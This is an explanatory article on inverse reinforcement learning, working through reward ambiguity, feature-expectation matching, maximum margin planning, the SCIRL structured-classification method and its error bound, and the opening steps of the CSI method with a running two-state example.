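# Inverse reinforcement learning by structured classification and likelihood models of the expert

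## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why is it hard?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher records the behaviour of an expert, the human or artificial agent being studied, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

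One reason to learn a reward from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and many other things. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently state the weights. Another reason is scientific. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) recounts that Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in 1998, suggested it could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour. The methods have since been applied at large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110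 million trips and which improved route quality by 16–24%.

### The forward problem

Nearly all of this work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward today.

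A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, either a fixed action for each state or a probability for each action. The value function of a policy is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s]

The Q-function is the same quantity with the first action left free. The agent takes action a now, whatever the policy recommends, and follows π afterwards:

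Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), summing over next states s′

In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value under that same policy. Finding such a policy for a given reward is the forward problem. When the transition probabilities are known, standard planning algorithms solve it by applying Bellman equations repeatedly until the values stop changing.

The running example is an MDP with two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "move". The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is 0 for each step the agent begins in A and 1 for each step it begins in B. The expert moves from A to B and then stays there. Its total discounted reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 starting from B, and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 starting from A. This policy is optimal because staying in A delays the reward and leaving B gives some of it up.

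### Rewards that are linear in features

Large problems have too many states to infer a separate reward for each. Researchers usually describe states and actions by a short list of features φ(s,a), such as "is in the right lane" or "has hit another car", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). The task is then to infer the weight vector w.

This assumption has a convenient consequence, on which several later methods depend. Put the weighted sum into the definition of the Q-function. The weights do not change over time, so they come out of the expectation:

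Q^π(s,a) = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t,a_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)] = w·μ^π(s,a)

The vector μ^π(s,a) is the feature expectation, the expected discounted sum of features after taking action a in state s and then following π. It depends on the policy and the transitions, but not on the reward. The Q-function is therefore linear in the feature expectations, with the same weights w that define the reward. Averaging over start states and the policy's first actions gives a single vector μ(π), and the value of the policy is w·μ(π).

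In the example, let one feature indicate A and the other indicate B, so the true weights are (0, 1). The quantities for the expert's policy are as follows.

| State | Action | Feature expectation (A, B) | Q-value under the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| A | move | (1, 1) | 1 |
| B | stay | (0, 2) | 2 |
| B | move | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |

The third column can be worked out from the expert's behaviour and the transitions alone. Only the last column needs the reward.

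### The inverse problem, and how it differs from copying

In the inverse problem, we know everything in the MDP except the reward. We also have either the expert's policy or, more realistically, a set of demonstrations, which record states and the actions the expert took in them. The task is to find a reward that explains this behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave algorithms for both versions in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

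An obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, distinguish learning the expert's policy from learning a reward that can explain the behaviour and then optimising it. Cloning is simple and often works. Its best-known weakness is that small prediction errors carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse and lead to further errors. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare the two approaches using a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction but not what to do at a junction the expert never reached, whereas a robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a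 route through streets it has never seen.

A reward can also remain useful after a change in the environment that makes a policy fail. Suppose somebody swaps the controls in the two-state example, so that "stay" now moves the agent and "move" keeps it where it is. A clone of the expert still chooses "move" in A, so it remains there forever and earns nothing. An agent that has the reward (0, 1) and knows about the swap will plan again and go to B. This argument assumes that the inferred reward is a good one, and inferring a good reward is the hard part.

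### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

For a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the condition. Write the reward as a vector r with one entry per state, let P_E be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert chooses the actions, and let P_a be the matrix for an alternative choice. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative,

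(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every entry. The product (I − γP_E)⁻¹r is the vector of values that the expert's policy achieves. The condition therefore requires that the expert's action should lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

Now let r be the same constant c in every state. Every policy then has value c/(1−γ) from every state, so the two sides of the comparison are equal and the condition holds. This makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Any constant reward, including zero, is therefore a formally correct answer to the question "for which reward is this behaviour optimal?", even though it carries no information about what the expert wants.

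Constant rewards are only some of the many rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. In the two-state example, the condition reduces to r_B ≥ r_A. The true reward (0, 1) satisfies it, and so do (0, 100), (−5, −4) and (3, 3). More demonstrations would not help, because we already know the expert's whole policy. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell (1998) with observing that the problem remains ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

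Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves every preference between policies unchanged, and so does a less obvious change called potential-based shaping. But even a change of scale can matter when someone uses the reward for something new. The original demonstrations fit both (0, 1) and (0, 100), but if moving from A to B later carried a penalty of 5, the agent should stay at A under (0, 1), where the move gains only 1, and go to B under (0, 100).

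Ng and Russell added a preference among the candidate rewards. Their method chooses the bounded reward that maximizes the expert's action's lead over the next-best action, summed over states, minus λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. In the running example, with rewards bounded between −1 and 1, the summed lead is 2(r_B − r_A), and the method returns (−1, 1) for any λ below 2. That is the true reward doubled and shifted down by 1, so it ranks all policies correctly. For any λ above 2, the method returns the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists. They also tested the method on a 16 × 16 gridworld, where the optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the true optimal policy in 94% of states, though the method was given the complete optimal policy. They warn that when demonstrations conflict, as when an expert pursues several subgoals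 in turn, the original formulation is likely to return the zero reward.

### Two criteria of success

The constant reward shows that "explaining the behaviour" is too weak a goal by itself, and it is worth separating two things that a successful method might achieve:

- (a) The expert is optimal, or nearly so, under the learned reward.
- (b) Any policy that is optimal for the learned reward does well under the true reward.

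Criterion (a) concerns the fit to the demonstrations, while criterion (b) is the one that matters to someone who plans to train a robot on the learned reward. Arora and Doshi recommend a measure of the second kind, inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the expert's policy and the policy obtained from the learned reward. They prefer it to counting the states in which the two policies agree, because one wrong action in a crucial state can spoil the whole task. Inverse learning error can be computed only in tests where the experimenter already knows the true reward.

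Criterion (a) does not imply criterion (b). Under a constant reward, the expert in the two-state example is exactly optimal, so (a) holds. But "always stay" is also optimal, and starting from A it earns 0 under the true reward, while the expert earns 1.

Ruling out constant rewards does not fix this if the expert need only be nearly optimal. Take the reward (0.001, 0), which has the preference backwards, so that its optimal policy is to go to A and stay there. The expert falls short of that policy by only 0.001 from either state, so (a) very nearly holds, but an agent that starts in A and optimises this reward again earns no true reward. A guarantee that the expert is nearly optimal therefore means little unless we know how large the differences in the learned reward are. If the learned reward makes the expert's action strictly the best in every state, the expert's policy is the only optimal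 one and (b) follows, at least as far as matching the expert goes. This is a good reason to seek a margin, as Ng and Russell did.

(b) does not imply (a) either. If two routes are equally good under the true reward, a learned reward may penalise the one the expert happened to take and still produce an excellent policy.

### Guess, solve, compare

Abbeel and Ng sidestepped much of the ambiguity by aiming at a good policy and leaving the true reward unrecovered. Their argument rests on the linearity shown above. If a policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weight vector w of length at most 1,

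|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

So the policy performs within ε of the expert whatever the true weights are. Matching the expert's feature expectations μ_E is enough, and we can estimate μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations.

The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, does this in a loop:

1. Choose any policy, compute its feature expectations, and call this point μ̄.
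2. Take the difference w = μ_E − μ̄ as the current guess at the reward weights. If its length is at most ε, stop.
3. Solve the forward problem for the reward w·φ, and compute the feature expectations of the policy that results.
4. Draw the line from μ̄ to this new point, move μ̄ to the place on it nearest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

The guess in step 2 rewards whatever the expert does more often than the learner and penalises whatever the expert does less often. The point μ̄ usually lies between the feature expectations of several policies, and an agent can achieve it on average by choosing one of those policies at random at the start of each run. The other algorithm, the max-margin method, replaces the guess in step 2 with the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.

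In the two-state example, with A as the start state, the expert's feature expectations are (1, 1). If the first policy is "always stay", its feature expectations are (2, 0), and the guess is w = (−1, 1). The optimal policy for that reward moves to B and stays, which matches the expert exactly, so the difference μ_E − μ̄ becomes zero and the loop stops on its next pass. The projection method uses this difference as its weights, so they shrink towards zero as it succeeds, and the final w is useless as an account of what the expert wanted. The method's useful output is a policy, or a mixture of policies.

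Abbeel and Ng proved that for k features both versions stop after at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) passes. The number of demonstrations that suffices also depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In a 128 × 128 gridworld with 64 features, their method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than simple forms of cloning needed. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because it used an exact planner that knew the transition probabilities, which the cloning baselines did not use.

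Abbeel and Ng also tested their algorithm in a driving simulator, on five styles that one of them demonstrated for two minutes each. After 30 iterations, a person chose among the resulting policies by inspection, and the chosen policies reproduced each style at least qualitatively. The learned weights mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a "nice" driver and +0.234 for a "nasty" one, who tried to hit other cars. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, and the weights on those lanes were nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

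### The cost of the loop

Step 3 takes the most computation because it solves a complete forward problem on every pass. Rawat and Rust give operation counts for an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions. One round of updates to the value function takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, and the number of rounds grows as the discount factor approaches 1. Policy iteration converges in only a few rounds, but each takes on the order of |S|³ operations. For the 128 × 128 gridworld, which has 16,384 states, one round takes about a billion operations with the first method and over four trillion with the second. A program that exploits the fact that each cell leads only to its neighbours would need far fewer. Such savings are not enough for a problem with many continuous variables, because a grid with 100 points for each of six variables has a trillion states. Reinforcement learning with function approximation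 can replace exact planning, but it introduces errors into step 3 and requires a great deal of interaction with the environment or a simulator.

All of this work goes into policies for rewards that the next pass will discard. One family of methods uses the demonstrations more directly by borrowing from supervised learning. It trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, as cloning does, but designs the classifier so that its scores also yield a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) introduced the first of these methods, SCIRL. SCIRL learns the reward without solving a forward problem, and it guarantees that the expert is nearly optimal under that reward, which is criterion (a).

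The other family of methods starts by assuming a model of how the expert chooses. The most common model is the softmax expert, who takes better actions more often but does not always take the best one. Such a model gives every possible demonstration a probability under every candidate reward, so we can look for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. A constant reward no longer explains the demonstrations perfectly, because under it the expert in the two-state example would choose "stay" and "move" with equal probability.

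## How does structured classification produce a reward?

SCIRL gives its classifier features that contain information about the future, so the weights the classifier learns are also the weights of a reward function. The method requires a classifier that works by scoring actions.

### Classification with scores and margins

A score-based classifier assigns a score to each action in each state and predicts the action with the highest score. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum w·f(s,a), where f(s,a) is a list of features of the state and the action. Training sets the weights w.

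Many weight vectors may predict every recorded action correctly, some of them only just. Large-margin training therefore requires the expert's action to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, usually 1. For each recorded state s_i, in which the expert took action a_i,

w·f(s_i,a_i) ≥ w·f(s_i,a) + 1 for every other action a

Doubling the weights doubles every lead, so a margin of 1 means little unless something limits the size of the weights. The method therefore takes the shortest w that meets all the conditions. This hard-margin problem has no solution if, for example, the expert took different actions in the same state.

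A soft margin allows violations at a price. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, a doctoral thesis on SCIRL and related methods, describes the version that SCIRL uses, which Taskar and colleagues proposed in 2005. It minimises

J(w) = (1/N) Σ_i [ max_a ( w·f(s_i,a) + L_i(a) ) − w·f(s_i,a_i) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where N is the number of recorded states and L_i(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The square bracket is zero if the expert's action leads by the full margin, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The constant λ sets how heavily long weight vectors count against the fit.

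Klein minimises J by subgradient descent, a form of gradient descent that works even where the maximum has kinks. On each pass, the program finds the action with the highest score plus margin in every recorded state. It moves the weights towards the features of the expert's action and away from those of the action it found, then shrinks the weights slightly. The margin also rules out the trivial answer w = 0, which would give J = 0, the lowest possible value, if L were zero everywhere. With the margin, w = 0 incurs a penalty of 1 for every example.

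So far this is just cloning. The scores reproduce the expert's choices, but there is no reason to think that they measure long-term reward.

### Maximum margin planning

An earlier method accounted for long-term consequences by classifying whole plans. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted a mobile robot to turn maps of sensor readings into sensible routes. The input to their classifier is a whole MDP, such as a map with features for each cell, and the label is a policy, such as a route a person has drawn across it. A policy's score is the total reward it collects, w·Fμ, where F contains the features and μ is the number of times the policy visits each state and action.

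The margin grows with the difference between the two policies. A route that shares most of its cells with the expert's route may lose by a little, while one that goes somewhere else entirely has to lose by a lot. For training map i, with a vector l_i that charges for each departure from the expert's route, the hard-margin condition is

w·F_iμ_i ≥ max over policies μ of ( w·F_iμ + l_i·μ )

There are too many possible routes to score each one, but a planner can find the maximum on the right because it is the value of the best policy in an MDP whose reward is w·F_i + l_i. Each training step solves this forward problem once for every training map. This was practical for Ratliff and colleagues because they used A*, a fast search algorithm for routes. In problems with no such specialised planner, the method takes as much computation as the guess-and-solve loop of Abbeel and Ng.

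Planning did seem necessary for their task. From a single example path on a satellite image, their method learned to follow roads, and from a different path it learned to keep to the trees. It carried both behaviours over to a part of the map it had not seen. On a second set of maps, from laser scans, they trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. It typically got between 70% and 85% of moves right, yet its routes matched the examples poorly. This is unsurprising, because if errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would complete a 20-move route without an error only about once in 26 attempts.

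Maximum margin planning is still used as a teaching example, and Gammelli and colleagues present it as one of three popular methods of inverse reinforcement learning.

### SCIRL: one action per state

SCIRL returns to the small labels of ordinary classification, one action for each state, and puts the long-term structure into the features instead. Klein and colleagues replace f(s,a) with an estimate of the expert's feature expectation μ^E(s,a). The algorithm is short:

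1. Record states s_i and the expert's actions a_i.
2. Estimate μ^E(s_i,a) for every recorded state and every available action.
3. Train a large-margin classifier whose score is w·μ^E(s,a).
4. Output the reward R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) are the reward features. The feature expectations are no longer needed.

This works because of the linearity described earlier. Under the reward w·φ, the Q-function of the expert's policy equals w·μ^E(s,a), so the classifier's score is a Q-value. Arora and Doshi describe w as a parameter that the Q-function and the reward share. If the classifier is right in a state, the agent cannot gain under the learned reward by taking a different action there once and then following the expert. A policy is optimal if no such change improves it in any state.

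With one feature per state, the difference in score between the expert's action and an alternative is γ times the left-hand side of the inequality in Ng and Russell's condition for optimality. SCIRL with a hard margin therefore imposes their condition at the recorded states, but with 1 instead of 0 on the right-hand side. A constant reward makes the left-hand side zero, so it satisfies their condition but not SCIRL's.

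The two-state example shows this in numbers. Subtracting the feature expectation of the alternative from that of the expert's action gives (−0.5, 0.5) in both states, so both margin conditions reduce to

0.5 (w_B − w_A) ≥ 1

The shortest weight vector that satisfies this is (−1, 1), which gives the same correct ranking that Ng and Russell's method found. A soft margin with a large λ shrinks the weights without changing their direction. How often each state appears in the demonstrations makes no difference.

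### Estimating the feature expectations

The remaining work is estimating μ^E in step 2. Each component of μ^E is the Q-function that the expert's policy would have if the corresponding feature were the reward, so any method that evaluates a fixed policy can estimate it. Evaluating a fixed policy is much easier than finding an optimal one. The choice of method depends on the information available.

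*A known model.* If the transition probabilities are known, there is an exact formula. Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features per state, P_E the transition matrix under the expert's policy and P_a the transition matrix for action a. Then

μ_a = Φ + γ P_a (I − γP_E)⁻¹ Φ

In the example, (I − γP_E)⁻¹Φ has the rows (1, 1) for A and (0, 2) for B. Choosing "stay" in A gives the features of A immediately, plus half of the row for A, which is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). The matrix inverse takes the most computation, but a program has to compute it only once for all features and actions.

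*Recorded transitions.* Without a model, Klein and colleagues use LSTD-μ, an adaptation of least-squares temporal differences, a standard method for estimating value functions from data. It assumes that μ^E(s,a) is approximately a linear function of some features ψ(s,a), with a coefficient matrix Ξ, and looks for coefficients that are consistent from one step to the next: the estimate at (s,a) should equal φ(s) plus γ times the estimate at the next state s′ and the action the expert would take there. If the matrices Ψ, Ψ′ and Φ̃ collect the features of the recorded pairs, of their successors and of the reward, the solution is

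Ξ = ( Ψᵀ(Ψ − γΨ′) )⁻¹ Ψᵀ Φ̃

The data should include actions that the expert would not normally take. Klein and colleagues suggest collecting them by letting the expert act and occasionally substituting a random action. This also requires knowing what the expert would do in each state that follows.

LSTD-μ appears to need less data than solving the forward problem. Klein tested it on an inverted pendulum, in a loop like Abbeel and Ng's that learned from 100 expert transitions and a varying number of random ones. One version estimated feature expectations with LSTD-μ, and the other took nearly exact ones from a simulator. Across 100 repetitions, adding random transitions improved both versions in the same way, so the need for data came mainly from the planner.

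Researchers now usually call these quantities successor features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces them to work by Dayan in 1993 and to later work on transferring skills between tasks that differ only in their rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) estimates them by using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a matrix M that predicts the next step's features from the current ones. The successor features are then (I − γM)⁻¹φ(s,a). Without the penalty, and with the same features in both roles, this calculation gives the same result as LSTD-μ.

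With a simulator and a way to follow the expert's policy, one can start in each of the N recorded states, try each of the |A| actions, and follow the expert from there, repeating this K times for each state and action and averaging the discounted features. This takes K × N × |A| rollouts, or 20,000 for 400 states, 5 actions and 10 repetitions.

All of these need some information about actions the expert did not take. Often there is none, so Klein and colleagues offer a shortcut. The shortcut is explained after the error bound, which does not cover it.

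### The error bound

Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal under the reward that SCIRL returns, provided that the classifier and the feature expectations are accurate. Let V* be the optimal value function for the learned reward R, and V^E the value function of the expert's policy for the same reward. Then

0 ≤ E[ V*(s) − V^E(s) ] ≤ C_f/(1−γ) · ( ε_Q + ε_c · 2γ‖R‖∞/(1−γ) )

The average is over ρ_E, the expert's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the expert spends in each state.

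- ε_c is the classification error, the probability under ρ_E that the classifier's action differs from the expert's.
- ε_Q measures the error in the feature expectations. For each state, take the error in the score of each action, w·(μ̂ − μ^E), and subtract the smallest of these errors from the largest. ε_Q is the average of this spread. An error that is the same for all actions does no harm, because it does not change their order.
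- ‖R‖∞ is the largest absolute value of the learned reward.
- C_f is a concentration coefficient, which measures how much more often some other sequence of policies could visit a state than the expert does. It is (1−γ) Σ γ^t c(t), where c(t) is the largest ratio, over all states and all sequences of t policies, between the probability of being in the state after t steps and its probability under ρ_E. It is never below 1.

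The proof has two steps. The first reduces a long-term shortfall to a one-step one. Define g(s) = max_a Q^E(s,a) − V^E(s), the gain from one departure from the expert's policy. The optimal policy's total advantage over the expert is at most the discounted sum of the gains g along the path that the optimal policy takes:

V* − V^E ≤ Σ γ^t (P_*)^t g

where P_* is the transition matrix under the optimal policy. That path may run through states the expert rarely visits, whereas the errors are measured where the expert does go. Multiplying by C_f makes up for the difference, and the average shortfall is therefore at most C_f/(1−γ) times the average of g.

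The second step bounds the average of g by comparing the classifier's action first with the best action, then with the expert's. The classifier picks the action with the highest estimated score, so its true Q-value is below the best one by at most the spread of the estimation errors, which averages ε_Q. Where the classifier agrees with the expert, their actions have the same Q-value. Where it disagrees, the two actions still earn the same immediate reward, because R depends only on the state, so their Q-values can differ only in the discounted value of what follows. All values lie between −‖R‖∞/(1−γ) and ‖R‖∞/(1−γ), so this difference is at most 2γ‖R‖∞/(1−γ). Disagreement has probability ε_c, which gives the last term.

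The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, perfect feature expectations and C_f = 1, its most favourable value, a classification error of 5% allows a shortfall of 9. No policy can fall short by more than 20 in this setting, and the bound reaches 20 at an error of about 11%. In the two-state example, the bound is infinite because the expert ends up in B and never leaves, so ρ_E gives A no weight, while other policies do return to A. SCIRL still finds a correct reward there. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the size of the shortfall.

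The bound also concerns only criterion (a). Klein and colleagues point out that it does not depend on the scale of the reward, so one can fix the length of the weights to rule out tiny rewards. This does not ensure that the reward meets criterion (b). In the two-state example, the reward (1.001, 1) is not small, but it misleads an agent in the same way as (0.001, 0).

### When is the expert's policy uniquely optimal?

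Klein and colleagues conclude that the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for the learned reward if the feature expectations are exact and the classification error is zero. This conclusion would also give (b), and it is correct under two further conditions.

The expert's action must have strictly the highest score. A tie means that another action is equally good under the learned reward, yet a classifier can still have zero error if its tie-breaking rule happens to favour the expert. In the extreme case, w = 0, where all actions tie, Klein and colleagues treat the classifier as guessing at random. Its error is then (|A|−1)/|A|, the worst possible, and training is very unlikely to end with w = 0. A hard margin rules out ties at the recorded states.

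The other condition is that the demonstrations cover every state. Adding a state C that the agent cannot reach from A or B shows why. In C, "stay" remains there and "move" goes to B. If the true reward is (0, 1, 5), the expert would stay in C. Demonstrations from A and B never visit C, and SCIRL returns (−1, 1, 0). Under this reward the best action in C is to move, even though the classification error under ρ_E is zero and the feature expectations are exact. Klein states the coverage condition for the corresponding result about CSI, a later method, but not for SCIRL.

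Real demonstrations will rarely meet the first condition everywhere. Rawat and Rust report a general objection that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than all alternatives, when in practice experts are inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and the features leave out things the experts care about. A soft margin lets SCIRL run on such data, but the theorem assumes an expert with one fixed action per state, and each inconsistency adds to ε_c.

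### The shortcut for expert-only data

Suppose the only data are the expert's own transitions. They are enough to estimate μ^E for the actions the expert took but not for the others. The shortcut fills the gap by assuming that a wrong action merely delays the expert by one step:

μ̂(s,a) = γ μ̂(s,a_E) for every action a other than the expert's action a_E

Klein and colleagues describe the lost step as time spent in a virtual state with no features. Klein's thesis compares it to a passenger in a driving-school car briefly pressing a pedal, after which the driver corrects at once and carries on. Klein warns that the assumption is poor for systems in which a single mistake cannot be undone.

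With the shortcut, SCIRL has few requirements. *Structured Classification for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the work, lists what the approach does not need: complete trajectories, a simulator, the transition probabilities, repeated solutions of the forward problem, and access to the expert's policy throughout the state space. Each of the more accurate estimates described above needs at least one of these or some data from other actions.

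The price is visible in the two-state example.

| State | Action the expert did not take | Exact feature expectation | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | move | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |

The expert's action minus the alternative is now (0.5, 0.5) in A and (0, 1) in B. The margin conditions become w_A + w_B ≥ 2 and w_B ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies them is (1, 1). These weights give a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

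Under the shortcut, the lead of the expert's action is always (1−γ) w·μ̂(s,a_E), which is 1−γ times the expert's own value from that state. The classifier therefore no longer compares actions and only requires the expert to have a high value in the states where it was seen. A constant reward of 1 gives a lead of exactly 1 in every state of every MDP, so the shortcut removes the protection against constant rewards that the classifier was supposed to provide. This happens because an agent in state s collects φ(s) whatever it does next, but the shortcut leaves φ(s) out of the lost step for untried actions. Using φ(s) + γμ̂(s,a_E) instead would give the exact answer for "stay" in A, but it would make both actions look the same in B, so B would contribute nothing.

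A constant reward is always a candidate under the shortcut, but its weight vector is not always the shortest. If the discount factor in the example is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the hard-margin weights are about (0.12, 1.10), which rank the states correctly. At 0.5 or below, the weights are (1, 1), which give a constant reward.

With a soft margin, the weights depend on how often the expert visits each state, because each recorded state has a limited effect on them. Let p be the share of recorded states that are A. For moderate values of λ, the weight on B is 1 and the weight on A is p/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1. With λ = 0.1 and equal numbers of visits, the weights are still (1, 1). If the expert is in A once and in B nine times, they are (0.5, 1), which ranks the states correctly, but only because the expert spent most of its time in B.

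The time the expert spends in each state can also mislead. Suppose "move" works only one time in ten from A, and the recordings stop soon after it succeeds, so nine in ten recorded states are A. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut returns roughly (1.07, 0.31), which wrongly favours A. The exact feature expectations still favour B because they reflect the expert's repeated attempts to leave A.

The simplest version of SCIRL adds another approximation by estimating μ̂(s,a_E) from the single recorded trajectory, as the sum of discounted features from s to the end. The estimate for the last state includes only that state's own features, so its reward has to be large to produce the required margin. For a recording of one visit to A and nine to B, a hard margin gives a reward of about (0.004, 2), which is close to twice the true reward only because the recording happened to stop in B. The approximation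 helps when demonstrations end at the goal, but otherwise it assigns a high reward to whatever state the expert was in when the recording ended.

### The experiments

Klein and colleagues tested this simplest version on a simulated three-lane highway with random traffic. The car can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on, and it can leave the road on either side. The expert's reward favours speed, penalises leaving the road, and penalises collisions even more. There are 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position (9), the nearest other car's position (3 across and 9 along the road) and the speed (3). These features do not indicate what matters for driving well. Klein and colleagues contrast them with the features in an earlier study, where even random positive weights led to acceptable driving.

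SCIRL received n trajectories of n steps each, with n from 3 to 20, for a total of 9 to 400 transitions. Each experiment ran 50 times. The policy that is optimal for the learned reward was scored by its value under the expert's true reward, averaged equally over all states. This is criterion (b), which the theorem does not cover.

With about 100 transitions, SCIRL performed as well as 70 iterations of Abbeel and Ng's projection method, even though the projection method had exact feature expectations and an exact planner at every iteration. Both were close to the expert. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was also about a hundred times faster than the projection method. The same classifier with ordinary features did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten.

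The last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because SCIRL's reward went to a planner that knew the transition probabilities. The ordinary classifier had a separate feature for every state and action, so it could not generalise to states it had not seen. Some of the gap comes from the planner's extra knowledge, as it did in Abbeel and Ng's comparison with cloning.

The shortcut did well even though a constant reward was available here too. With one feature per state, it can only produce weights that are positive for states in the recordings and zero for the rest, so it learns a kind of smoothed record of where the expert goes. An expert driver is rarely in a collision or off the road and soon gets up to speed, so this record is probably a good stand-in for the reward on this task.

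Klein's thesis adds a harder test of generalisation, the mountain car. A car in a valley is too weak to climb straight to the goal and has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The demonstrations all start far from the goal, with the car at rest or moving away from it, and none of them covers a car that is near the goal but rolling backwards. But the evaluation starts from random points across the whole state space. Klein gave SCIRL 10, 30, 100 or 300 transitions and repeated each experiment 100 times.

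With 30 or more expert transitions, SCIRL reached the goal faster than either alternative did with any amount of expert data. The alternatives were a support vector machine that cloned the expert and relative entropy IRL, which also learned from 1,000 short random trajectories. Once the data included a complete trajectory, SCIRL came close to the expert. Part of this success may be due to the end-of-recording effect, which would have raised the reward at the goal because complete trajectories in this task end there. In a second highway study with 100 repetitions, SCIRL's lead over relative entropy IRL was much smaller.

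SCIRL can learn a reward from expert data only, but turning that reward into a policy can require other data. In the mountain car experiment, the algorithm that did this used the same 1,000 random trajectories. Klein also helped try to apply SCIRL to a robot arm controlled by a brain–computer interface. The method produced a reward, but the team ran out of time to collect the data they needed to optimise it, so they never found out whether the reward was any good.

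## Can the reward be computed from any classifier's scores?

SCIRL works only with a classifier whose scores are linear in its features, and those features must estimate what follows each action. *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) removes both requirements. Its method, CSI (cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning), computes a reward from the scores of almost any classifier.

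### The reversed Bellman equation

A planner starts from a reward and looks for the optimal Q-function, which satisfies

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b)

One can also start from the other end. Take any function q that assigns a number to each action in each state, and define

R_q(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b q(s′,b)

*Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification*, a short comparison of SCIRL and CSI, calls this the reversed Bellman equation. By construction, q satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for the reward R_q. That equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so q is the optimal Q-function for R_q. If q is a classifier's score function, the action the classifier predicts is therefore optimal under R_q.

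With the true Q-values of the two-state example, the formula returns the true reward. For "move" in A it gives 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and for "move" in B it gives 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. But the argument does not require q to be accurate. Even a table of random numbers is the optimal Q-function for some reward, so R_q can be informative about the expert only if q is also informative about the expert.

### How CSI works

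CSI consists of two ordinary supervised learning problems with a calculation in between:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's states and actions, and keep its score function q.
2. For each recorded transition from s_i to s′_i by action a_i, compute r_i = q(s_i,a_i) − γ max_b q(s′_i,b).
3. Fit a regression model that predicts r_i from s_i and a_i. This model is the learned reward.

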